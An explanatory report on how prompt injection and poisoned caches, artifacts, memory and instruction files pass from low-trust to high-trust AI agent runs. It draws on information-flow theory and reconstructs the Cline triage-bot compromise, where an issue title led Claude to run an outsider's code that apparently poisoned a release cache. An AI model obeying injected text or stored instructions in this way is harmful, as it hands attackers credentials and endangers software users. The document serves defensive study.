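# How shared caches, artifacts, memory and workspaces carry compromise from low-trust to high-trust AI agent runs

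## How separate agent runs come to share state

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works toward a goal by using tools. It searches the web, reads files, runs commands or sends messages, then uses the result to choose its next step. Six national cyber security agencies issued joint guidance on such systems in May 2026. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers language models that work with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, named privilege escalation among the risks, meaning that someone with few rights in a system uses rights that nobody gave them. With agents, this can happen without a break-in to the privileged part of the system, when an agent that strangers can reach saves something that a more powerful agent later reads.

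An *agent run* is one execution of an agent with a fixed set of inputs, tools and permissions. Suppose a software project starts a run whenever a member of the public reports a bug. The run receives the report and the project's code. Its tools let it search the code and post a reply, and its permissions allow nothing else. Every night, a different run builds and publishes the program. This run holds the release credentials, which are the secret keys needed to send users a new version. The two runs never exchange messages, but they may well use some of the same files.

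### Why outside text makes a run low-trust

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction when it appears in an agent's input. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. A database engine can keep a command separate from the data it handles, but a language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text that contains both the developer's instructions and a stranger's document. For example, a candidate might hide text in a CV to influence the score it gets from a recruiter's system. Developers can train models to resist such text or mark outside material as data. Both methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a firm boundary, and David C doubts that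 one will ever exist.

An attack can do more harm when the model has tools. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it *agent hijacking* when an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will take in. NIST lists emails, websites and code repositories among the sources of such data. Possible harms include stealing the user's data and running malicious code.

A *low-trust run* is any run that outsiders can start or influence, for example by opening an issue (a public bug report or request) or publishing a web page that the agent reads. A *high-trust run* has valuable permissions, such as access to release credentials or private data, or the power to act for a user. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent reading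 a stranger's email should be able to do only what its owner would let a stranger do.

This is a good rule and easy to apply to a single run, but it is much harder to apply when the stranger's text reaches the privileged run indirectly.

### Two workers and a notebook

Two people work different shifts at a storage depot and share a notebook. The day worker talks to anyone who comes to the counter but has no keys. The night worker has keys to every unit and never meets customers. A visitor tells the day worker that the owner of unit 12 wants it left open for a delivery, and the day worker writes this in the notebook. That night, the night worker reads the note, recognizes the handwriting and opens the unit.

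Withholding credentials from agent runs that handle untrusted input is sensible, but it doesn't protect a system if a run with credentials acts on what those runs leave in shared state. The privileged run can then follow an outsider's instructions because it treats them as another agent's trusted output, even though no low-trust run ever held a credential.

Permission systems for agents can fail in the same way. A permission check determines whether a particular run may take a particular action at that moment. The low-trust run is allowed to write to the shared store, and the high-trust run is allowed to read from it and to publish software with its own credentials. Every check passes, but the origin of the content has been lost. If the store returns only the content, the later run cannot apply the Willison and Bista rule to itself.

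*Shared state* is anything that one run can write and a later run can read. Most of it is visible and exists for good reasons, but it can also serve as what security theorists call a covert channel, a path that carries information even though nobody designed or authorised it for communication. Four kinds of shared state matter most for agents.

### Build caches

A *build pipeline*, or CI/CD, is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish software. Many of these jobs start on a fresh machine and would have to download the same libraries every time if they had no cache. A *cache* is a store of files that one job saves so that later jobs need not fetch or compute them again. It typically holds downloaded packages and intermediate build outputs, according to *Dependency caching*, which covers the pipeline service of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Jobs share these files only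 to save time, and a job should always be able to regenerate them if the cache is empty.

Jobs write to the cache without anyone's approval. GitHub's *Dependency caching reference* describes the sequence. A job looks for an entry under a particular name, or key. If it finds one, the service copies the saved files onto the job's machine. If not, the job does the work itself and, if it succeeds, saves the result as a new entry for other jobs to use.

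Which jobs can read that entry depends on the *cache scope*, the set of jobs allowed to read or write the same entries. GitHub sets the scope by branch (a line of work on the code), not by job. A run can restore entries from its own branch and from the default branch, the project's main line, but not from sibling branches. A job that answers bug reports and a job that publishes releases can therefore read the same entries if both run on the default branch, and the files are restored exactly as the earlier job left them. GitHub tells users to treat restored files as untrusted input. It has also restricted which jobs can write entries. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) reports that until June 2026, even jobs that outsiders could trigger were able to save entries that trusted jobs would later restore.

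*Cache poisoning* means placing altered content in a cache so that a later job restores and uses it. An outsider who can run code inside a low-trust job can do this without an AI agent, and the job that restores the files is often an ordinary script with no model in it. Agents make the attack possible even for someone who can't run code on the project's machines and can only write text where the agent will read it.

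The self-hosted version of GitHub deletes cache entries that no job has used for seven days. Once a repository's caches exceed a size limit (10 gigabytes by default), it also deletes entries, starting with the least recently used. Both rules favour entries in regular use, so an altered file that a job restores every night could stay in the cache for much longer than a week.

### Artifacts

An *artifact* is a file that one pipeline job saves for another job or for users. GitHub's *Workflow artifacts* lists compiled programs, test results, screenshots and logs as common examples. Engineers share artifacts more for coordination than for speed. For example, if one job compiles a program, another tests it and a third publishes it, passing along a single file means that all three handle the same program.

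A pipeline run's artifacts can have more writers than is obvious, because the run usually calls ready-made components, some from other organisations. In an older server edition, GitHub gave everything called within a run write access to that run's artifacts. Later jobs and anyone who downloads the files can read them. How long artifacts last depends on the service and its settings. That server edition kept them for 90 days by default, while CircleCI's *Uses for artifacts (and limitations)* gives a limit of up to 30 days for a competing service.

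A job can discard a suspect cache entry and download the library again. But a suspect artifact may be the only copy, in which case the receiving job must either use it or stop.

### Persistent memory

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. *Persistent memory* is information that an agent system stores in one session and supplies to the model in later ones, so that users do not have to explain the same project again and a long task can continue after an interruption.

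Software developers can add such memory to their own agents. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives its Claude model a directory of files, which Claude checks before starting a task and updates with its progress as it works. The developer's application stores the files and decides which sessions share a directory and when old files expire, though Anthropic recommends deleting those that have gone unread for a long time. The developer's choices therefore determine how far a bad entry spreads. If an application uses one directory for all its customers, an entry that one customer causes the agent to write can reach every other customer's sessions.

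Consumer assistants draw on a wider range of material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, though these vary by plan and region. Anyone can send an email, so some of the source material may come from strangers. The process of writing memories has also become less visible. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that when the feature began in April 2024, the system relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has compiled memories from many conversations without waiting for a request. Users can review and correct a summary, but it does not show everything. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so users who want to remove the information have to delete both.

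*Memory poisoning* means causing a system to store false or hostile content in persistent memory and use it later. The delay distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection. Schneider (2026), in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, points out that an injection that isn't stored succeeds or fails within a single session, whereas a stored one might enter in February and do damage in April. By then, an investigator may be unable to find the source if the system summarised weeks of email without recording which message led to which memory. Schneider is a consultant who sells security assessments, but the point about timing follows from how persistent memory works.

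### Workspaces and their instruction files

A *workspace* is the set of files and folders an agent works in, including instruction files that it reads at the start of a run. For a coding agent, it is usually a copy of a project's repository. People, agents and the installation programs that agents launch all write to it. It lasts until the project ends or somebody cleans it up.

Agents read instruction files before anything else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Teams put build commands and conventions in it and share it with the code so that every member's agent behaves alike. AGENTS.md is an equivalent format that works across vendors. OpenAI says it was released in August 2025 and that more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted it. Claude Code also has a memory that works much like these workspace files. The agent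 keeps its own notes for each repository and loads the first part of their index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into every conversation. The notes stay on the machine until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

How far the software trusts an instruction file can depend on where the file is stored. If a project's CLAUDE.md imports text from outside the project folder, Claude Code first asks the user to approve the import, because someone else may have written the CLAUDE.md. Files in the user's personal configuration folder usually load their imports without asking, on the assumption that the user wrote those files. The assumption is normally correct, but a program running with the user's rights can often write to the same folder, and what it writes there may inherit the trust. The software security foundation OWASP, in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026),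 extends this concern to memory files, local settings and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Developers think of these as conveniences, but in practice they are part of the agent's "trusted operating environment".

### Execute, obey, believe

Stored content can do harm in three ways, and they call for different defences.

A computer may execute a shared file as code, which is the main danger with caches and with artifacts that contain programs. Once the high-trust job runs an altered library, the attacker's code has whatever access that job has. The attack doesn't depend on persuading a model, so training the model to be more suspicious doesn't prevent it. It might help to check where the file came from or to refuse to restore it.

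A model may *obey* it as an instruction, as the night worker did with unit 12. Memory entries and instruction files carry this risk, though the model won't always comply. Anthropic warns that Claude may fail to follow even legitimate instructions in CLAUDE.md, especially vague or conflicting ones, so a line planted by an attacker can fail too. If it works, the harm can extend as far as the permissions of the run that reads it.

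A model may also *believe* the stored text and reason from it as though it were true. In an innocent example from OpenAI, a memory that the user is in Singapore outlasts the trip, and a request for takeaway food brings up restaurants in the wrong country. A planted falsehood about a supplier's bank account would work the same way. This is probably the hardest of the three cases to filter, because the text contains no command for a filter to find.

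One file can do more than one of these things. AGENTS.md gives the model instructions, but agents that read it will also try to run the test commands it lists, so text in the file can end up executed as code.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that a given set of access rules allows a flow from low trust to high trust, but not that anyone has used it. Incident reports, such as those on the compromise of the coding agent Cline, show that a route worked against real defences at least once. Most of these reports come from the affected companies and the researchers who found the flaw, and they give little idea of how common such cases are.

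Researchers' demonstrations show that a boundary in a specific product could fail on the date it was tested. The researchers choose the target and conditions, and the vendor may have changed the product since. Observing commercial products in everyday use can show that people are trying a technique, but a recorded attempt may not have succeeded.

Of these sources, only controlled experiments yield rates under known conditions. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Some studies count a hostile entry that gets into memory, while others count only a harmful action that follows from it, so their percentages may not be comparable. The agents in these experiments also tend to be simpler than those in use. Tests of isolation designs measure what a defence blocks and how much it reduces the agent's speed or usefulness,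 and their results hold for the attacks the testers tried.

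## What information-flow theory says about low-trust writes and high-trust reads

In the 1970s, computer scientists studying shared mainframes worked out why two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Programs written by different people ran side by side on these machines and used the same files, and most of these researchers wanted to stop secrets from leaking. The same mathematics, with the direction of flow reversed, applies to someone who runs AI agents and has to keep bad data out.

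### Lampson's leaking program

Suppose a customer runs somebody else's program on private data. Even if the customer blocks its access to everything else, the program might still pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named this problem and listed all the ways he could think of for the data to leak. The program can store the data until its owner next calls it, or write it to a file that the owner collects later. It can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, sending a signal that another program running at the same time can read from the changes in speed.

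Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds: storage channels, which one program writes and another reads; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and *covert channels*, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". Of these routes, only the signal in the machine's speed is covert. A shared cache or memory file is a storage channel, since one run writes it and another reads it.

That is mildly good news, because storage channels are the easier kind to close. Lampson thought fairly straightforward techniques could close them, and that the main difficulty was finding all the storage. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels would reduce efficiency only a little, while closing covert ones seemed to slow performance unreasonably. Caches and memory directories at least have names and access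 settings, which should make them easier to find and close.

Lampson's remedy would not suit many agents, because they use persistent memory to keep information between calls. Under his rules, a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next, and any untrusted program it calls must obey the same restrictions.

### Is a poisoned cache a covert channel?

Shared agent state reverses the classic case, in which a secret leaks from a high level to an accomplice at a low level who knows where to look. Here, untrustworthy data moves up from a low level to a high one, and the receiver is the victim. Lampson mentioned a closer danger, that the program might not do what it promised. He saw no general technical cure short of certifying the program, but noted that wrong results would at least leave the customer with evidence. An altered library leaves less evidence,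 since a release that contains it can pass its tests and work normally for most users.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* reserves the term "covert" for communication that violates a system's intended multilevel policy (the rules that rank users and data by level), though it acknowledges that others use the term more broadly. By a similar test, a cache is a covert channel if its owner has prohibited outsiders from influencing releases and the cache lets them do so anyway. Without such a rule, the cache is working as configured and is not a covert channel.

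MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which K. J. Biba set out the model discussed below, also applies the word "covert" to integrity. It divides sabotage into direct attacks, such as attacking someone with a knife, and indirect ones, such as poisoning their food, and calls the indirect kind covert. Cache and memory poisoning fit this second description well. The usage is loose because the channel itself need not be hidden. The system provides it for moving files, and anyone with access can open them.

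### Denning's rule about chains

Most access controls in the mid-1970s checked each immediate access but ignored the paths that access rights opened up in combination. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) models those paths using objects that store information, processes that move it, and security classes. The relation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a flow that these relations don't permit.

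The relation has to be transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A value that may move from A to B and from B to C can already get from A to C, so a policy that allows both steps but forbids A → C contradicts itself. Transitivity also means that if each operation is secure, every sequence of them is secure, so it is enough to check operations one at a time.

Denning's model also has an operator, ⊕, that gives the class of information with several sources. If a program computes a value from inputs of classes a and b, the result belongs to class a ⊕ b, the lowest class into which both inputs may flow. For example, when classes represent secrecy levels, a report that draws on one secret file and one public file is secret. If every pair of classes also has a highest class that may flow into both, the classes form a *lattice*.

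Information can flow without anyone copying it. If b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who later finds b still at 1 learns that a was not 0, even though the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. An agent has the same problem even if a stranger's text only affects which of two approved actions it takes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, connects Denning's work to agents' tool calls and memory updates, and concludes that harm can come from influence as well as content.

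One of Denning's examples closely resembles two agent runs that share a file. Denning split a short program between two processes that run one after the other and share one variable, c. The first process sets c to true if a secret value a is false, and otherwise leaves it at false. The second sets b to true if c is false. At the end, b always equals the secret, yet b still has the lowest secrecy label. When the first process doesn't change c, it doesn't change c's label either, even though the unchanged value reveals the secret. The second process then starts with a clean label of its own, because the system does not keep the first process's label. One fix is for the first process, when it ends, to raise the label of everything it could have changed.

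For agents, this means the store must also hold the label, so that the label outlasts the run.

### Biba's two rules

Biba's report, written for the US Air Force, turned the lattice from secrecy to trustworthiness. It gives an integrity level I to every subject s, such as a running program, and to every object o, such as a file. The strict version of the policy has two main rules:

- s may write o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).
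- s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).

A subject may not write to a higher level or read from a lower one. A third rule lets a subject start other subjects only at its own level or below. The secrecy rules of the same period were the reverse, forbidding a subject to read secrets above its level or to write information it held to a lower one.

The read rule is needed because a reader may act on what it reads, even though reading a bad file doesn't damage anything by itself. MITRE's example is a library routine that plans transport routes, used by many unimportant programs and by a logistics program that matters in a national emergency. If someone less trusted than the logistics program can alter the routine, the program can fail even though nobody has changed the program itself. The report also treats execution as a form of reading, because a running program gets its instructions by reading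 a file. The rule therefore applies equally to a library that a release job executes and a memory entry that a model follows or treats as true.

The report proves that the two rules together stop low-integrity information from rising through any number of steps, so an attacker can't get around them by going through several honest intermediaries. Suppose subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. For each step i, the read rule gives I(sᵢ) ≤ I(oᵢ) and the write rule gives I(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ I(sᵢ). Together, these give I(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ I(oᵢ), so no object can have a higher integrity level than the one before it.

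However, the proof assumes that the levels are assigned correctly. If an administrator assigns a high level to a folder that strangers can write to through an unnoticed route, the system is unsafe even though the proof is valid.

### A triage run, a release run and one store

Let T be a triage run that reads public bug reports, with I(T) = 0. Let R be a release run that writes a published package P, with I(R) = I(P) = 2. Both runs use a shared store X. The owner has decided that nothing from level 0 may influence P.

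Suppose an ordinary permission system lets T write to X and R read from X. Information can then flow from T through X to R, and R then writes to P. By Denning's rule, the owner has permitted the flow they wanted to forbid.

Under Biba's strict rules, no integrity level the system assigns to X lets T write it and R read it. T can write X only if I(X) ≤ 0, and R can read X only if I(X) ≥ 2.

| Level of the store X | T writes to X | R reads from X |
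|---|---|---|
| 0 | permitted | blocked |
| 1 | blocked | blocked |
| 2 | blocked | permitted |

Cutting either step blocks the path. If X is at level 2, T can no longer save files there, and the release run carries on as before. GitHub cuts the path here by giving jobs that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the cache. If X is at level 0, T keeps its store and R has to get its files elsewhere. Splitting X into two stores, one for each level, cuts both steps but duplicates some work. This matters little for a cache, whose contents R can rebuild, but more for a memory that is useful only because it carries over what earlier runs learned.

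Biba also described a more permissive version, the *low-water-mark* policy. Here a subject may read anything, but its own level falls to match the worst thing it has read:

I′(s) = min(I(s), I(o))

where I′(s) is the level after the read. Suppose X is at level 0. R starts at 2, reads X and drops to min(2, 0) = 0. It can no longer write P, so the outsider's data does not reach users, and neither does the release. The MITRE report calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of the files it needs and can recover only by starting again. An agent operator has a further reason for concern. If R reads X every night, anyone who can get T to save a single file can stop every release.

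A variation lowers the level of objects instead. X falls to 0 when T writes to it, and P falls to 0 when R writes a package based on X. The package still gets published, but it is marked as contaminated. The report rejects this variation for protection, since careless programs would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level, but recommends a similar record for auditing where attacks are unlikely.

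For general use, it recommends the strict rules, partly because they are simple enough to enforce and verify. For users who find them too cumbersome, it offers the ring policy as a fallback. This policy keeps the write rule but drops the read rule, so each program must check for itself whatever it reads from lower levels. With X at level 0, the ring policy permits both steps in the example, and P's safety depends on R's checks. A project that guards its release credentials carefully but lets the release run read any shared file has, at best, a ring policy.

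### Why labels spread in language-model agents

Denning could calculate labels because the source of a conventional program shows which variables each statement uses. If c is the product of a and b, it depends only on those two. With a language model, there is no comparable record of which inputs each part of the output depends on. Its context may combine information from many sources, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, and any of them might have affected any part of the answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) conservatively concludes that, for now, we can only assume a model's output carries every label in its input. If a run reads ten reviewed files and one bug report from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards has to carry the bug report's low-trust label.

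Some recent agent software implements the low-water mark almost literally. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a "floating" label that summarizes everything a computation has read so far. After the program fetches a page from an untrusted website, the label includes that site, and the program gets an error if it tries to write to a destination that requires the user's own level of integrity.

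Shared state makes the problem worse because a run that has dropped to level 0 saves its notes at level 0. A later run that reads one of these notes also drops to level 0 and saves more notes at that level. Eventually nearly everything in the store is untrusted, and the labels no longer help decide what to use. Security researchers call this label explosion or label creep.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to measure label creep, the surplus labels that cautious merging adds because of inputs that did not actually flow into a tool call. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its method removed 50.0% of these labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Misses matter because the next run gets no warning when a label is wrongly removed.

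Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, applied Biba's strict integrity rules and the matching secrecy rules to an agent that keeps results between requests. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking with attacks planted in the data. In runs without an attack, turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of all trials, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required more trusted input. Many of those plans were legitimate, since tasks such as paying a supplier's invoice require using data from the invoice.

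This experiment is better evidence of the drawbacks of strict labels than of their security benefit. Attack success fell from 0.4% to zero over 949 trials, but it was already low because the agent's planner never received untrusted tool output. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed memory poisoning.

### When a summary loses its source

Labels can also disappear when an agent summarises text for its memory. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries often weaken the indication that a claim is unverified, and compressed memories often drop it.

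Information-flow theory treats a summary as a value computed from its inputs, so it can be no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input. In Girrens and Wang's system, a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity, and the label returns with the text when a later request retrieves it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) likewise requires that taint marks, the labels software attaches to data when the agent reads it, persist across sessions.

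The software around the model has to keep the trust label attached to the data, because a model misled by an attacker may leave the label out of its summary. Plain-text memory files have no protected place for the label. A line at the top saying "source: unverified email" is ordinary text that the next summary can omit.

### Endorsement, and what makes it sound

Biba's rules, applied strictly, would bar the release run from using any bug report, even one that a maintainer had confirmed. Practical systems therefore need *endorsement*, which means deliberately raising a label after a check. It is the integrity counterpart of declassifying a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

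Every endorsement is an exception to the proof, so an attacker who controls the check can send anything through. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic address this with a property called robustness, which for secrets means that attackers cannot use the release mechanism to extract more information than its designers intended. They also extend the idea to endorsement. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) state that, for agents, the value being checked may determine whether it passes but must not influence what the check expects or how the check works.

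Their example is an agent that has to find a Python package for printing coloured text and sees the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that has never seen the post works out the right package from trusted sources, and ordinary code tests whether the name in the post matches. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a name of their choosing through it. Asking a second language model whether the package is right would not be a sound check, because an attacker could choose a name worded to persuade that model.

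In the triage example, R might want a library that T saved in X. R can compute the file's fingerprint, a short value that in practice changes whenever the file does, and compare it with the one in a list that the maintainers reviewed. If the two match, it doesn't matter who put the file in X. But the fingerprint in the list has to come from a source at level 2. If the list is also in X, T can replace the file and the fingerprint together, and the check will still pass.

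Restricting the form of the data does not fully protect the run that reads it. Suppose T may write only "yes" or "no" to X, to say whether a change is ready to publish. That answer cannot contain an instruction, but a false "yes" can still lead to a bad release. Seip and colleagues argue that, for agents in general, one bit from an untrusted source can be enough to steer a trusted model down a path the attacker has prepared.

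An endorsement should also be narrow. In *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, a payment tool may accept an amount taken from an untrusted invoice if it is under a cap. The amount keeps its untrusted label, so no other tool can treat it as verified. A system that relabelled the whole invoice as trusted would also approve the bank account printed on it.

Free text is the hardest thing to endorse. A trusted list can supply the right fingerprint for a library, but a claim such as "the maintainers have agreed to skip the tests this week" usually has no independent copy to check it against. A person could ask the maintainers, but if that person sees only the triage run's summary, the attacker may have written part of the case for approval. Seip and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests begin to approve them without looking.

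## Two cache compromises reconstructed from incident reports

For seven weeks, the open-source AI coding agent Cline had almost exactly the arrangement in the triage example, with a low-trust run and a release run sharing one store. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program. In May, an attacker used a poisoned cache to publish malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Both projects published post-mortems, and outsiders reconstructed parts of the attacks from public logs. Only the Cline case involves an AI agent, but nobody has fully documented the credential theft in that case, and there is much better evidence about the cache in the TanStack case.

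### How Cline's triage job shared a cache with its nightly release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a pipeline job that started Anthropic's Claude whenever somebody opened an issue, so that people reporting bugs would get a quick first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. The job put the issue's title directly in Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages. A stranger could therefore write a title that led Claude to run the stranger's code on the job's machine, as the security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026).

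The maintainers had allowed the job to read the repository and write to issues, but not to change the code. The only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone reviewing the job in isolation might reasonably have expected nothing worse than a stolen key and some strange replies to bug reports.

But the triage job ran on the repository's default branch, as did the nightly job that published preview versions of Cline. Since GitHub sets cache scope by branch, the two jobs could read and write the same cache entries. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), even a job that doesn't explicitly use caching has this access, so a maintainer reading the triage job's configuration could easily have missed the connection.

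The nightly job restored the project's libraries from this cache before building the program. It looked them up under a name derived from the project's list of library versions and, according to a comment in its configuration, reused them only if the list matched exactly. That check protects against outdated libraries but not altered ones, because it compares the list and doesn't examine the cached files.

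GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which should have protected the genuine libraries. Khan and Cline both describe a way around this that required only permissions the triage job already had.

In Biba's terms, the cache was at level 0, because strangers could write to it through Claude, but the nightly job read it as though it were at level 2. Khan advised against using caches in jobs with access to production credentials, since the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes on a build. Cline's production release job already followed this advice, but its nightly job did not.

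### Why nightly credentials could publish production releases

The credentials in the nightly job could also publish production releases, so a compromise of that job could endanger production users as well as people who chose to install preview versions. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that requirement gave little protection against someone who had the credentials.

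Cline distributes its editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both marketplaces tie publishing tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its production and nightly extensions under the same publisher. It distributes its command-line program through npm, a registry for JavaScript packages. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of the program as the same package. Storing separate tokens for the nightly and production jobs would have made no difference, since either token could have published either version.

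The approval requirement applied to Cline's release process, but someone with a copy of the token could skip that process and publish from their own computer.

Khan recommended a separate publisher and a separate package for nightly versions, so that someone who stole the nightly credentials could harm only people who use previews. This matters because the nightly job was the more exposed of the two jobs, and Cline had by then passed five million installations.

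### Private reports and failed nightly runs

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan followed up with an email on 8 January, a direct message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and a last email on 7 February, which produced only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and later called its response to the original report unacceptable.

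Khan had tested the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's repository, using a personal Anthropic key. Claude ran the planted code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. These tests are good evidence that an issue title could get an outsider's code running in a job set up like Cline's, but they didn't extend to Cline's real cache or credentials. In an update quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan stressed that he had done no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

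But the mirror was public, so strangers could see the test issues. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a forensic investigation, done with the help of an AI agent, that recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on Cline's real repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's disclosure, with a title that closely copied Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The account opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

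Khan had been checking Cline's public job logs for attempts to exploit the flaw. Several nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February. A cleanup step that very rarely fails had stopped without output, and the restored cache apparently lacked the libraries it should have contained. Khan concluded that somebody had poisoned the cache, possibly with Khan's own published research software, which leaves this trace when it malfunctions.

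That is strong evidence of tampering, and it comes from the person best placed to recognise it. But a failed cleanup step does not show that the attacker obtained credentials from those runs.

### The token Cline failed to revoke

Cline began replacing its publishing credentials on 9 February. It replaced the two marketplace tokens, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page.

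The next day, someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline emailed Khan anonymously, and Khan forwarded the information to the company. Cline replied on 11 February that it had now replaced every publishing credential. It had also audited all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. Checking past releases cannot reveal a stolen token that nobody has used yet, though the audit result may well have been correct.

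At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish cline@2.3.0. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline called this payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but users who updated Cline got a second agent they hadn't asked for, and whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

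The security company StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, fourteen minutes after it appeared. StepSecurity noted that a user account had published it manually, whereas legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline and carried provenance, a record linking each package to its source code and build process. Cline released a corrected version at 19:23 UTC and deprecated the unauthorised one seven minutes later.

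That left it available for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News (2026), which also reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected is uncertain, since automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. Cline says the incident did not affect its editor extensions.

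### What is known about the theft

Cline has confirmed that its triage job was open to prompt injection, that the job shared a cache with the nightly release, and that somebody used an exposed npm token on 17 February. Bargury's archived issue shows that somebody tried the injection on the real repository. There is no direct evidence that the token left the nightly job. The planted code was meant to fetch another script, but the script's owner has since deleted it and Bargury couldn't recover it.

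In its post-mortem, Cline wrote only that an attacker "could" have replaced the cache entries, and that the nightly job "would" then have restored them and given the attacker access to the publishing secrets. Khan called the triage job the most obvious way in but said the starting point was unclear. By contrast, The Hacker News described the cache route and then stated that "this is exactly what happened".

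Some published accounts also disagree about timing. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That date is right for the unauthorised release, but Cline had removed the triage job by then, so anyone who used the job to steal the token must have done so earlier. Bargury dates the theft too early, to 03:51 UTC on 28 January, when the hostile issue appeared. The nightly job ran at about 02:00 UTC, so if the token was stolen through the cache, the theft probably happened no earlier than the next run, almost a day later.

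It is also unclear whether the same person opened the January issue and published the February release. Bargury attributes both to the same account holder with high confidence. However, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of Bargury's investigation in progress, lists as an open question whether a third party had obtained the stolen tokens and published the release. The issue came from an identifiable GitHub account, but the release was published under Cline's own npm account, which doesn't reveal who was using it.

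The cache route is still the best explanation. It accounts for the hostile issue, the failed nightly runs a few days later and the working token that turned up after them. Any other explanation would require a separate leak of the same credential at around the same time. That makes the cache route likely, but it is an inference from the order of events.

### TanStack's poisoned cache had no AI agent behind it

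The TanStack attacker got in through a pull request. On 10 May 2026, they forked TanStack Router, one of the project's libraries, under an unrelated name, and they opened the pull request from that fork the next morning. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes what happened next almost minute by minute.

TanStack's ordinary test job didn't run because no maintainer approved it. But another job, which measured how a proposed change would affect the library's size, started automatically because its settings bypassed the approval normally required for first-time contributors. Those settings also gave it access to the main repository's cache. To measure the size, the job had to build the proposed code, which meant running it.

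The attack did not require a language model to read or obey anything. The attacker signed the malicious change with the name "claude", but TanStack identifies this as a made-up identity unconnected with Anthropic's model. The case is therefore evidence about what a shared cache can carry once an outsider's code is running in a low-trust job, but not about how easily an outsider can persuade an agent to run such code.

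At 11:29 UTC on 11 May, the size-measuring job saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry under the name that TanStack's release job would later look up. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch. The cache entry remained, but anyone who looked at the pull request afterwards would have seen an empty contribution.

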